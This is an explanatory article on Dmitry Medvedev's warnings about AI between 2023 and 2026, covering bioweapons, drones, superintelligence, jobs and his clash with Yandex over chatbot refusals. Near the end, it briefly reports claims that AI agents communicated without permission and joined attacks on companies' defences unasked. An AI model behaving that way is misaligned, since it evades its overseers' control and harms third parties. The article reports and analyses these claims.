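# Dmitry Medvedev's warnings about AI as a danger to humanity, society and the state, 2023–2026

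## Medvedev's office, channels and first position on AI

Dmitry Medvedev is deputy chairman of the Security Council of Russia, which advises the president on national security. He was president himself from 2008 to 2012. Between 2023 and 2026 he warned in articles, social media posts and speeches that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers people, society and the state. The dangers he named range from weapons and accidents to the effects of chatbots on public life. In a September 2026 post, he considered whether AI will destroy humanity. He doubts that it will, and insists that Russia must not fall behind in building AI.

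A few terms recur in the argument. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request, as ChatGPT does. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. None of these implies the others. For example, an autonomous weapon may work exactly as its owner intends, and people could lose control of an AI system without anyone dying.

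### What the deputy chairman can decide

Medvedev trained as a lawyer in Leningrad, worked alongside Vladimir Putin in the city's administration in the 1990s and ran Putin's presidential campaign in 2000. He was president for four years, with Putin as prime minister, until the two exchanged jobs in 2012. Medvedev stayed prime minister until January 2020. On 16 January 2020 Putin sent parliament a bill to create a new post, deputy chairman of the Security Council. Under the bill, the president appoints and dismisses the deputy chairman and decides the post's powers, according to Interfax's *Putin introduces Duma bill on Security Council deputy chairman* (2020).

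The legal position is fairly clear. Under the Russian Federation's *О безопасности* (2010), the federal law on security, the Council is an advisory body that the president forms and heads. Its permanent members, the deputy chairman among them, have equal rights when they take decisions. Those decisions come into force only once the president approves them, and from then on they bind every state body and official. So Medvedev has a say in decisions that can bind the whole government, and cannot put a single one into effect. (The signature under the original 2010 law is, as it happens, that of President Medvedev.)

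Putin set out the deputy chairman's powers by decree in March 2020. The deputy chairman takes part in making foreign policy, prepares an annual report on national security, checks whether officials carry out the president's instructions and holds planning meetings with other Council members. A Moscow Times opinion article, *Medvedev’s Security Council Role Makes Him And it More Interesting* (2020), gave more weight to a less prominent power, the right to appoint a range of officials in the Council's secretariat. It argued that the Council's formal sessions mostly announce decisions others have already made, and that the real work goes on in the secretariat, which Nikolai Patrushev had run as secretary since 2008. It was unclear at the time whether Medvedev would gain any control over the secretariat.

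By 2023, Medvedev seemed to have little power in the Security Council. The fullest account is Pertsev (2023), *‘Everything he does is meant to avoid suspicion’*, an investigation for Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet that the authorities have outlawed. Two sources close to the Kremlin told Pertsev that Nikolai Patrushev, then the Council's secretary, still ran it and that Medvedev had an auxiliary role with ill-defined duties. The seat did give Medvedev regular access to Putin. Pertsev's sources are anonymous and some may hold grudges, but their accounts of Medvedev's role are consistent with each other and with the law. Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, is now the Council's secretary.

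As deputy chairman, Medvedev comes closest to executive power when he chairs the Council's inter-agency commissions, standing groups of ministers and agency heads that each draw up measures on one subject. Putin has put him in charge of at least two. One deals with migration (TASS, *Putin creates Security Council commission on migration policy, chaired by Medvedev*). The other, which Putin set up in April 2022, bears more directly on AI. According to Interfax's *Medvedev appointed head of commission to ensure Russia's sovereignty* (2022), its task is to make Russia's critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend, independent of foreign technology by equipping it with Russian electronics, hardware and software. Its members include the interior, defence, finance and digital development ministers and the heads of the central bank, the Federal Security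 Service (FSB) and the nuclear corporation Rosatom. As chairman, Medvedev can set the agenda and press these officials for results, but the measures need someone else's authority to take effect.

In December 2022 Putin gave Medvedev a further post, first deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production. Meduza's *Putin creates new position for Medvedev, appointing him first Deputy Chairman* (2022) reported that the holder may call meetings and set up councils and working groups within the commission. A source close to the government told Pertsev that the post had made the elite take more notice of him without adding any real authority.

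Much the same is true of Medvedev's leadership of United Russia, the ruling party, which he has chaired since 2012. In 2021 he expected to lead the party's list in the parliamentary election and then become speaker of the lower house. Putin refused both, according to Pertsev's sources, one of whom called Medvedev the party's figurehead. A party congress unanimously re-elected Medvedev on 6 December 2026. Lenta.ru's *Путин встретился с Медведевым в Кремле* (2026), which reported his meeting with Putin afterward, still gave his title as deputy chairman of the Security Council.

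The main job of coordinating AI policy has gone to other people. In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI, co-chaired by Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and the Kremlin's deputy chief of staff, Maxim Oreshkin. Its remit includes analysing the "key risks and threats" that AI creates and coordinating measures against them, which is close to the subject of Medvedev's warnings. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists members including the defence minister, the director of the FSB and the chief executive of Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Medvedev is not on that list, which may be incomplete.

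### Where the statements appear

Medvedev opened a public channel on the messaging app Telegram in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By that autumn his posts averaged more than 2.25 million views each, according to the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center commentary *They Talk the Talk, But Do Russia’s Hawks Have Any Real Influence?* (Prokopenko, 2022). His posts also appear on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and on MAX, a messaging app that the state promotes as a domestic alternative to foreign ones. He publishes longer arguments as magazine articles.

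The public learns of Medvedev's speeches and official meetings mostly through TASS and RIA Novosti, the two main state news agencies. Their reports are good evidence of what he said, but not that it is true. He regularly speaks at the St. Petersburg International Legal Forum, which the Justice Ministry founded in 2011, with his backing as president, to showcase the rule of law in Russia. By June 2026, he was using the forum to demand that Western nations pay reparations for colonialism, according to Meduza's *SPILF was founded by a reform-era president* (2026).

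Medvedev seems to be the real author of the posts. Sources told Pertsev that Medvedev at least edits all of them and writes some alone. The posts are notorious for their tone. In April 2022 Medvedev dismissed reports of Russian war crimes as "fake cynical Ukrainian propaganda" and denied that a Ukrainian identity had ever existed, in a post that the Warsaw think tank OSW analysed in *Medvedev escalates anti-Ukrainian rhetoric* (2022). WFTV's *‘Bastards and scum’* (2022) described how Medvedev, once known as a moderating influence, was now threatening the West with nuclear war. For Medvedev's sixtieth birthday the business daily Kommersant published *«За меня такую штуковину никто не напишет»* (2025), a generator of insulting epithets drawn from the Telegram posts.

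Medvedev once asked Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, about an American law on seizing Russian assets abroad and about alleged Nazi monuments in Ukraine. When Alisa did not give the answers he wanted, he called it a coward and suggested that such reluctance badly damaged trust in Yandex's products. The Finnish outlet MTV Uutiset reported the episode, citing the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank.

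Medvedev speaks differently when he chairs official meetings. At a Council session on cybercrime, summarised in the Investigative Committee of Russia's *Chairman of the Investigative Committee Takes Part in a Meeting*, he said that digital technologies had "completely changed the whole world" and then discussed the threats they brought. At another meeting, on federal and industry projects that use AI, he said that state security will face more challenges as AI performs more tasks. The remedy he offered, according to ICT.Moscow's *Dmitry Medvedev outlined the importance of developing AI*, was a training range for information security specialists.

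The divide between Medvedev's meetings and his Telegram posts is not strict. On official visits to defence factories in 2023, he quoted Stalin and threatened anyone who disrupted state orders, Pertsev noted. In January 2024 Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024), a Moscow newspaper, covered a Telegram post about grounds for using nuclear weapons and Medvedev's remarks to a working group on arms production in the same article. On AI, though, he generally makes requests to officials in meetings and gives opinions in posts.

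### How analysts read the posts

Some analysts see the posts as Kremlin signalling. In the summer of 2025 US President Donald Trump announced that two nuclear submarines would move to "appropriate regions" in response to Medvedev's statements. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied on 4 August that Russian officials may differ in their assessments but that Putin sets foreign policy. NV's *ISW exposes Russia’s calculated use of Medvedev’s nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reports ISW's view that the Kremlin was deliberately playing down Medvedev's role to hide the posts' part in an information campaign aimed at the West. By contrast, an opinion article published the same week, The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Doesn't Matter. Stop Acting Like He Does* (2025), treated Medvedev as a marginal figure. It argued that Trump's reaction was unfortunate but did make clear to the Kremlin that nuclear threats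 of this kind were unwise.

Others see self-interest in Medvedev's posts. Prokopenko points out that Putin's press service gives him a digest of media and Telegram channels every morning, so a provocative enough post can get his attention. The posts may also have helped Medvedev with the Russian public, as his trust rating rose from about 20 percent before the war to 40 percent. Prokopenko found no sign that he had gained influence over decisions. Pertsev's sources add that Medvedev, after watching Putin humiliate advocates of dialogue with the West on the eve of the invasion, decided it was safer to give nobody a reason to bring up his own liberal past.

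The two readings are compatible, and Pertsev has evidence for both. Two employees of state-owned or pro-government outlets said the presidential administration had "strongly recommended" that they monitor the posts and write stories from them, several per post if possible. Their colleagues guessed that the purpose was to make Putin look restrained by comparison. Sources close to the Kremlin denied any clever scheme. They said the statements were Medvedev's own opinion and fitted the wartime line, and that Putin agreed with many of them. Medvedev probably writes for his own reasons, and the Kremlin amplifies what it finds useful.

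These readings concern posts about Ukraine, the West and nuclear weapons, and they apply only partly to AI. A post about chatbots contains no military threat, so there is less to signal. But the instruction to quote Medvedev matters for any subject. If state media have orders to turn each of his posts into news, a dozen Russian headlines about a warning on AI don't show how seriously the government takes it.

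### The meeting of 8 June 2021

Medvedev had a position on AI well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He set it out in official language at a meeting on protecting Russia's national interests in the development of AI. The quotations below are in TASS's English translation. TASS's pages give the day and month but not the year. *Russia's Medvedev Proposes Artificial Intelligence Regulations Within BRICS* (Ali, 2021), a news-wire story, gives the full date.

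Medvedev's central request, according to TASS's *Medvedev calls to think about possibly banning certain forms of AI*, was that Russia "formulate a position on sensitive issues". He listed three: a possible ban on using "certain forms of AI, if necessary", limits on its use in certain spheres, and "external control over developments in this sphere". He was asking officials to decide whether Russia wants a ban, not calling for one. The reports of the meeting do not identify the forms of AI, the spheres or the outside controller he had in mind, so it is hard to tell whether the resulting regime would be strict or light.

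Medvedev also worried about banning too much. He remarked that Russian officials know very well how to ban everything, and that bans do not always give the state better control. The main thing, he said, was "not to ban something that will become very important for human development" and leave Russia outside the process. He expressed this fear of falling behind two years before the warnings that made headlines, and it runs through his later statements.

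At the meeting, Medvedev said he wanted recommendations on the moral side of AI because "these ethical issues are not addressed anywhere". This was wrong, as the G20, which includes Russia, had endorsed AI principles in June 2019 that covered fairness, transparency and accountability, among other things. He could fairly have called such principles vague and non-binding.

ICT.Moscow's *Dmitry Medvedev proposed to formulate the position on ethical issues* (2021), a summary of RIA Novosti's report, gives some detail on what "external control" might involve. Medvedev listed ethical standards, a duty on developers to disclose their programs to the public, and external audit as matters still without regulation. Disclosure and audit would be familiar demands to many Western proponents of AI regulation. But Medvedev's list also included an industrial goal, that Russia should produce its own AI technologies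 and help them enter foreign markets.

Medvedev devoted a good part of his remarks to diplomacy. According to a second TASS report, he told the meeting that Russia definitely should not insulate itself and should argue its case in UNESCO, the G20, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the Council of Europe, "at least while we are still there". (Russia's membership of the Council of Europe ended nine months later, after the invasion of Ukraine.) He complained that European countries were working energetically on AI rules without inviting Russia. As an alternative, he pointed to BRICS, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, where he said China's strength in AI made cooperation "very promising". He proposed a BRICS document that could refer to model laws on subjects such as driverless vehicles and AI in healthcare, which each member could adapt.

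None of these reports mentions superintelligence, extinction or machines escaping human control. The Council's staff had similar concerns that summer. On 24 August 2021 Oleg Khramov, one of its deputy secretaries, told a military technology forum outside Moscow that AI was becoming a tool of geopolitical influence (TASS, *Artificial intelligence becoming tool of geopolitical influence*, 2021). The concern was that other countries would own the technology and write its rules.

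## Weapons, accidents and loss of human control

Medvedev also warned on VKontakte about biological terrorism and "the potential creation of novel biological weapons using AI", after a meeting of one of the Security Council's inter-agency commissions on the future of biotechnology. TASS quoted the post in English in *Medvedev sounds alarm on AI’s potential in biological weapons creation*, dated 4 December (2024, judging by its page number). At the meeting he had said of such weapons, "Today, we cannot tell who will use them or how." He wanted Russia to work constantly on its defences against bioterrorism.

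Medvedev described the use of AI to design or make a biological weapon. TASS opened its story with biological weapons that "integrate AI", which suggests, less plausibly, that the AI is part of the weapon itself.

### How AI could help to make a biological weapon

Medvedev singled out the combination of AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of genetic material, from single genes to whole viruses) as a risk. He acknowledged that the same advances could speed up the development of life-saving drugs. This overlap makes the risk hard to eliminate through regulation.

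Two kinds of AI are involved. Chatbots can explain published science and help a beginner work out why an experiment failed, which used to take an experienced colleague, so they might enable more people to attempt to make a weapon. Specialised models trained on DNA and protein sequences can propose molecules that do not exist in nature, and a laboratory can order the corresponding DNA from a commercial supplier. These models might help an already skilled team make a more dangerous weapon.

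Scientists have demonstrated some of these abilities. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and sixteen of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer, and the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders missed many of the new versions. A patch fixed most but not all of the problem.

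The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The experts were less sure how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and mastering the laboratory work, still hinder attackers. Medvedev's warning therefore falls well within mainstream scientific opinion. He also said that the number of biological threats keeps growing, but TASS's report includes no figures for this.

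### The *Expert* article and the American laboratories

Medvedev wrote most fully about technological danger in an article for the Russian business magazine *Expert*. TASS covered the article on 12 March 2026, and the quotations below use TASS's English translation, which varies slightly from one story to another. Besides AI, the article discusses "Ukrainian madness" in the West, mining on the Moon and the vulnerability of satellites, according to TASS's digest of it, *Breakthrough innovations, new threats to humanity*.

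Medvedev argued that technology has changed faster than people were ready for, and that there are "serious doubts" about whether it will keep bringing prosperity for the rest of the century. He didn't propose stopping, however, and wrote that progress requires deals with part of "that power which eternally wills evil and eternally works good". This is how the devil Mephistopheles introduces himself in Goethe's *Faust*, and it is a fair summary of Medvedev's attitude to AI, which he treats as a dangerous bargain that can't be refused.

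In the passage on biology, Medvedev raised the reasonable worry that genome editing and new ways of assembling viruses could produce new weapons, and that terrorists could get hold of them. He also repeated an old accusation that the United States has built a "global military biological network" with the Pentagon's involvement. He put it at about 400 dual-use laboratories in the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Africa and the former Soviet states, and alleged that their research lets the US "control the spread of epidemics" and study the genetic factors in people's resistance to disease. The passage does not mention AI, as TASS reports it.

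The US rejects this. Kyiv Post (2026) notes that Ukraine and independent experts also reject Russia's claims, made repeatedly since 2022, that US-linked laboratories in Ukraine were doing military research. The US does fund laboratories abroad, largely for historical reasons. Most of these facilities were once connected to the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to Leitenberg's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021). A US programme to secure former Soviet weapons sites then helped to turn them into public health laboratories. Leitenberg traces the accusation to Soviet-era stories that senior Russian officers who had run the country's biological and chemical weapons programmes revived from 1998. Nobody had heard some of these stories since the 1950s.

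The documents Russia has offered as proof do not support the charge. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov told a Moscow briefing that a joint Ukrainian-American project was treating bats as possible carriers of biological weapons. The Intercept (2022) read the document on the screen behind him and found that it only outlined a research proposal. Later that year Russia took a formal complaint to the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, only China voted with Russia, while the US, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

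Medvedev's numbers also vary. On 9 April, four weeks after the *Expert* article, TASS quoted him as telling a government commission that the West had "over 300 medical laboratories" working in breach of the convention. On 12 June 2026, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence declassified documents on American-funded laboratories overseas. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, puts the total at more than 120, in over 30 countries. That confirms a large network, but a much smaller one than Medvedev described. American funding does not show that a laboratory is developing weapons, and neither does the label "dual-use", which fits almost any place that handles dangerous germs.

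### Drones and the decision to kill

Medvedev wrote at greater length about drones, where AI plays a larger role. He expected "super heavy-lift" carrier drones to appear soon, each able to deliver hundreds or thousands of small ones. He added that better AI and data analysis had already solved the problem of control, allowing a single operator to assign tasks to a whole swarm. TASS's *Drone motherships capable of carrying thousands of UAVs coming soon* quotes him listing big cities, power supplies, defence factories and military bases among the targets. He thought drones would also suit criminals because they are cheap and easy to get. He mentioned smuggling, drug delivery and espionage, as well as drones that collide or fall on crowds.

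Medvedev's moral objection to drones starts from the operator's distance from the victim, which he says turns violence into "something like a thrilling shooter", lowers the threshold for using force and blurs responsibility. He placed this in "the near future envisioned by experts", but some of it has already happened. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used small drones, with operators watching through the camera, to hunt civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, and called the killings crimes against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

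Medvedev then turned to weapons that work without a human operator. The digest quotes him as writing that algorithms in autonomous combat systems "do not experience mercy or compassion". The longer quotation in TASS's *Use of drones creates new ethics of war* adds that they lack consciousness, with the word "yet" and an exclamation mark in brackets. He called letting such a machine decide who lives and dies an "eschatological paradox". Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world, and he seems to mean that people would be giving a machine a power of judgement they once reserved for God.

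The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long offered a serious reply to this common argument against autonomous weapons. He argues that a machine without feelings also has no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and so might one day break the laws of war less often than frightened soldiers do. That depends on how well the machine can tell a fighter from a civilian in conditions its makers did not foresee. Even if the machine were very accurate, it would still be unclear who answers for a wrongful killing, which is close to Medvedev's point about responsibility.

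A person in charge of a swarm of a thousand drones cannot consider each attack separately. At most, the operator chooses an area or a type of target, and software decides on the individual attacks. Medvedev presented the single-operator swarm as a solved technical problem, but he does not seem to have noticed that it leads to the machine decisions that trouble him a few paragraphs later.

Medvedev asked how autonomous weapons fit with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the 1949 Geneva Convention on civilians, and whether the world needs new treaties. He called this "a rhetorical question", presumably meaning that it obviously does. Russia, however, has long maintained that existing law is enough. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against.

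Medvedev does not object to military AI as such, either. He spoke on 30 September, apparently in 2025, as chairman of the board of trustees of Skolkovo, a technology park outside Moscow. He listed "security in the broadest sense and military technologies" among the fields in which Russia already uses AI, and insisted that AI must remain under human control. TASS's *Russia is actively using AI in military technologies* does not explain what kind of control he meant. RIA Novosti's *Россия использует искусственный интеллект в военном деле* (2026) reported that he again said on 28 August 2026 that Russia uses AI in military affairs, adding that this was well known. His position seems to be that Russia should have these weapons and that a person should stay in charge of them. This position is common among military powers, and its value depends on what being "in charge" means when one person directs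 a swarm.

### Factories and jobs

In the part of his *Expert* article on civilian AI, Medvedev wrote that if AI takes control of large production facilities that use critical technologies, this "carries global risks" much greater than the threat from hackers. TASS's digest doesn't give his reasons, but one can make a good case for the claim. A hacker has to break into a plant and usually work against the people and systems that run it, while an AI controller already has access and operators who are used to trusting it. If many plants run on the same model, they may also share a fault and fail in the same way at about the same time.

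However, well-designed plants have separate safety systems that shut a process down whatever the main controller does. The danger is greatest where a company removes those systems or lets the AI manage them too. The two threats Medvedev compares also overlap somewhat, since a hacker could take over the AI itself. In a September 2026 post quoted by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, he returned to the subject with the examples of colliding aircraft and a destroyed nuclear power plant.

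He wrote that AI "threatens the jobs of millions of people" and could lead to "exponential growth in unemployment". He also expected it to disrupt international chains of labour, probably meaning work such as customer support and basic programming, which companies in rich countries send to poorer ones and could now give to software. Traders and financial analysts were among the "elite professions" he considered at risk.

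His evidence for this last claim is weak. He wrote that AI is "just as effective as real crypto investors" at making a portfolio grow. But matching the average crypto investor is not hard, and crypto investors are a poor stand-in for financial analysts, many of whom spend their time on company accounts and clients rather than on bets. His forecast of exponential growth in unemployment also can't hold for long, because unemployment can't exceed the number of people who want to work. A more reasonable concern is that AI could remove jobs faster than people can retrain or find new ones, but TASS's account of the article includes no estimate of how many jobs have gone or when the losses would come.

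### Superintelligence and Asimov's laws

Medvedev wrote in the article that a superintelligent AI "is not at all obliged to follow" the Three Laws of Robotics, "since it will owe its origin not to humans, but to itself".

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov first set out the laws in full in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, except where an order would break the first law. It must also protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the other two laws. Because the laws are ranked, a robot would have to sacrifice itself if ordered to, but would have to refuse an order to kill a person.

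People still treat Asimov's laws as a possible basis for policy. Open Forum's *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) describes them as one of the most interesting attempts to regulate AI. Surov (2024), a researcher at ITMO University in St Petersburg, writes in *Законы робототехники Азимова* that they serve almost as commandments in debates about AI ethics, but that applying them raises fundamental difficulties. One difficulty is that programmers cannot easily define "harm". A surgeon cuts people open to help them, and a robot that had to prevent all harm might never let anyone drive a car. Asimov knew this, and many of his stories are about robots that follow the laws and still cause trouble.

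A superintelligence would not be bound by Asimov's laws, but no existing AI is bound by them either. Developers train their models to follow rules but cannot guarantee that the models will do so. Even an AI built entirely by people might ignore its rules, so the problem is more immediate than Medvedev's sentence implies.

The reason Medvedev gave, that such an AI "owes its origin to itself", presumably refers to AI designed by earlier AI systems, with each generation building a more capable successor with less human involvement. A central fear in AI safety research is that the rules people gave the first system might weaken or disappear during this process, while people become less able to check whether they still hold.

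A standard counterargument is that an AI system whose real goal is to protect people has a reason to build successors with the same goal, since successors with other goals would put people in danger. If that is right, an AI's origin matters less than the goals of the first system in the chain and how well it passes them on. But a first system with slightly wrong goals would have just as much reason to preserve the error, so the argument is only partly reassuring.

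### "Nobody gave it that task"

The *Expert* article describes AI that decides for itself as a future development. On 28 August 2026, Medvedev told participants in the Festival of New Media that something of the kind had begun. RIA Novosti's *Медведев предупредил о рисках утраты контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives the fullest account of his words. The translations here are new.

Medvedev remarked ironically that only the lazy are not writing about the threats from AI and how it is about to get out of control, but added, "And there are examples of this." He said that AI was already joining up with its "so to speak, possible partners", and that it was making bots to break into companies' defences, though nobody had given it that task. From there, he said, one could draw an apocalyptic scenario of where humanity is heading.

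The remarks broadly resemble findings published the same month by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that OpenAI agents had communicated without permission during a test and joined in an attack on another company. But Medvedev named no incident, company or model in RIA Novosti's account, so the connection is a guess. He may have had several news stories in mind, or a general impression of them.

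If he was describing real events accurately, AI systems had presumably acted against people's wishes. But loss of control also requires that people have trouble stopping the systems, and he did not say whether anyone had. That difficulty matters more for any claim about human survival. He did not say that catastrophe was the likely outcome either. At the festival where he also complained about Western AI companies, he said that people could not yet fathom AI and that in the next few years it would bring a huge number of surprises, "interesting, positive and, let's be frank, negative".

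## Generative AI as a danger to society and the state

Medvedev's warnings about chatbots mostly concern what chatbots tell people, who owns them and what happens to pupils who rely on them, rather than machines escaping human control. The earliest documented warning is his Telegram post of 19 May 2024 about Alisa, Yandex's voice assistant.

Putin had already set the official line on foreign chatbots at an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, where he said that some Western search engines and generative models "often work in a very selective, biased way". He argued that they overlook Russian culture or even "cancel" it because they are trained on Western data for a Western market. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023) reported his conclusion that Russia needed its own technology. Medvedev's post was awkward for this policy because he objected to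 the answers given by Russian technology.

### The dispute with Yandex

Alisa had run on Yandex's language model, YandexGPT, since 2023. The fullest account of Medvedev's conversation with Alisa is *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, by The Bell, an independent Russian business outlet. Quotations from the post here are translations by the outlets that reported it.

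Medvedev asked when the United States had passed its law on seizing Russian assets. He also asked where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement collaborated with the Nazis and whose name Russian officials invoke to portray today's Ukraine as fascist. The chatbot replied that it was "still just learning" and did not want to look stupid. Medvedev then asked for the straight-line distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukrainian forces often shell, and it gave 429 kilometres. He wrote that when he repeated the question, it did not answer directly, though it measured all other distances "perfectly well".

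These questions have factual answers. The distance the chatbot gave was right to within a kilometre or two. There are several Bandera monuments in western Ukraine, including a large one in Lviv. President Biden signed the assets law on 24 April 2024, less than four weeks before the post, so the date may have been missing from the model's training data. That does not explain the distance question, which the chatbot had answered a moment before. A filter on questions that mention Ukraine is a plausible explanation, as is the randomness built into chatbots' answers.

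Besides calling the chatbot a "terrible coward", Medvedev suggested that Yandex was afraid of offending its Western clients, according to Wolkov, Harward and colleagues (2024) in ISW's daily bulletin, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 19, 2024*. He then said the refusals gave grounds to treat Yandex's services as "very incomplete" and its current managers as foreign agents. The Russian state uses that label for critics and others it considers under foreign influence. Foreign agents can't run for election or publish advertising, among other restrictions, so this was a serious threat to the managers of a company that sells advertising.

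The threat came a few days after Yandex's Dutch parent company had handed the Russian business to a consortium of Russian investors. The Bell pointed out that the threat was therefore aimed at managers and investors who had chosen to stay in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that staying might no longer be enough to protect them.

Other outside observers also thought the post was about political control. Wolkov and colleagues thought Medvedev was angry because the model's answers did not match Russian propaganda. They expected officials to keep running into the well-known shortcomings of language models as the Kremlin tightened its control of information. Dobrynin (2025), in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, a report for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, thought Medvedev objected to Alisa because it had undermined the story that Ukraine is full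 of Nazis. According to Dobrynin, Medvedev called Alisa's creator a coward, but the other accounts say he meant the chatbot.

Medvedev wanted the chatbot to answer political questions and to give the answers he considered correct. Nothing in the accounts of the post suggests that he thought it was dangerous to people.

### Yandex's explanation

Yandex does not seem to have replied to Medvedev directly. The company's position came out eight days later, at a round table in St. Petersburg on rights in the digital age, where Valery Fadeyev, the head of Putin's Human Rights Council, made a similar complaint. He objected that Alisa and Marusya, a rival assistant from VKontakte, would not answer questions about whose territory the Donbas was or what had happened in Bucha. Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in early 2022, which Moscow denies. Fadeyev added that ChatGPT did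 answer, and that he had expected harsh propaganda from it but it gave one side's opinion and then the other's, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, replied that the refusals were not ideological. A language model imitates its training texts with some randomness, so it can give two answers with completely different meanings to the same question. On most subjects a mistake does little harm, but on some the company could face criminal prosecution. "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now," Kraynov said, because a bad answer would most likely have led to a ban.

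Kraynov described a company afraid of Russian prosecutors, which is more convincing than Medvedev's explanation that Yandex was afraid of its Western clients. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to fifteen years in prison. A company that can't predict every sentence its model will produce has a good reason to keep the model from discussing the war. Threats from Medvedev, the deputy chairman of the Security Council, give Yandex's managers another reason to be afraid.

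More balanced answers would not have satisfied every member of the council. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) quotes another member, Igor Ashmanov, who complained that the companies market the assistants as companions for children. "A child should have only one answer," he said, adding that even a teenager should not get several points of view on history.

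In 2023 Sergei Mironov, the leader of the party A Just Russia, complained to the prosecutor general about Kandinsky, a Sberbank image generator that drew the American and Ukrainian flags on request but not the Russian one. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, later said that prosecutors had summoned Sberbank and Yandex and advised them to "be more careful". Kandinsky now produces a fixed picture for state symbols, which Gref admitted made it less creative. These details come from Information World Watch's *The head of the Human Rights Council criticized "Alice" and "Marusya"* (2024), a blog's copy of a Russian news report, so they need some caution.

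### Censorship in Russian models

A developer can restrict a chatbot's political answers by selecting the texts the model learns from, as Chinese developers partly do, or by later training the model to decline certain questions. It can also add a separate filter that checks each answer and replaces it if necessary. A filter takes little effort to add, but it leaves the model's knowledge intact.

Alisa seems to use a filter of this kind. According to Respublica's *Censored AI*, when someone asked whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre, Alisa first answered accurately that there was no evidence of this and that many investigations pointed to Russian troops. A stock phrase about subjects on which it is better to stay silent then replaced that answer on the screen. Respublica is a Lithuanian civil resistance group, and a Ukrainian organisation that monitors Russian propaganda first published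 its article. It is hardly a neutral source, but anyone with access to Alisa can check the claim.

Respublica also reports figures from two sets of tests. Researchers at Ghent University compared 14 models from the West, China and Russia in the six official UN languages, counting both outright refusals and answers that left out key facts. YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat came out as the most heavily censored, ahead of the Chinese models. YandexGPT refused 27 percent of the questions in Russian but far fewer in other languages. In the second test, on seven common Kremlin narratives, Alisa refused to answer 86 percent of the time in English but never in Russian, where it repeated state propaganda 86 percent of the time.

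The two results are less consistent than Respublica implies. In the Ghent study the model refused more often in Russian, while in the other test it refused only in English. Different questions or different versions of the model could explain this. The second test is also very small, since its 86 percent is six out of seven. But both show that the answers depend heavily on the language of the question, and that Russian speakers fare worst.

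GigaChat is a clearer case of a chatbot changing after publicity. In August 2025 The Bell found that it was recommending news outlets that the Russian authorities had labelled foreign agents or "undesirable". According to Meduza (2025), The Bell reported a day after publishing this that GigaChat had begun to suggest TASS and RIA Novosti instead. Nobody has shown who ordered the change, but its speed suggests that somebody at Sberbank wanted to avoid Yandex's problem.

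Medvedev's pressure, or similar pressure from others, may have worked. Respublica reports that the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration later ranked chatbots by their commitment to "ideological sovereignty" and placed Alisa first. The nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin went further in December 2024, calling for a Russian AI that would answer "without thinking" that Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa belong to Russia, according to Dobrynin.

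### Slant in Western chatbots

Putin's charge of bias in Western models has some support. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (David Rozado, 2024) reports that most of 24 chatbots scored left of centre on a series of political questionnaires. But such tests are fragile, because models often give different answers when they are not forced to pick an option, as *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2024) shows. A lean to the left in American or European terms is also weak evidence of how a chatbot treats Russia.

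Some evidence on Russia, however, suggests that Western chatbots were at least as likely to be careless with Moscow's claims as to suppress them. In an older test, ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation about a third of the time, according to *You.com não respondeu*, a page from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which had asked the companies to respond. The models tested are long out of date, and the result may not hold for current ones.

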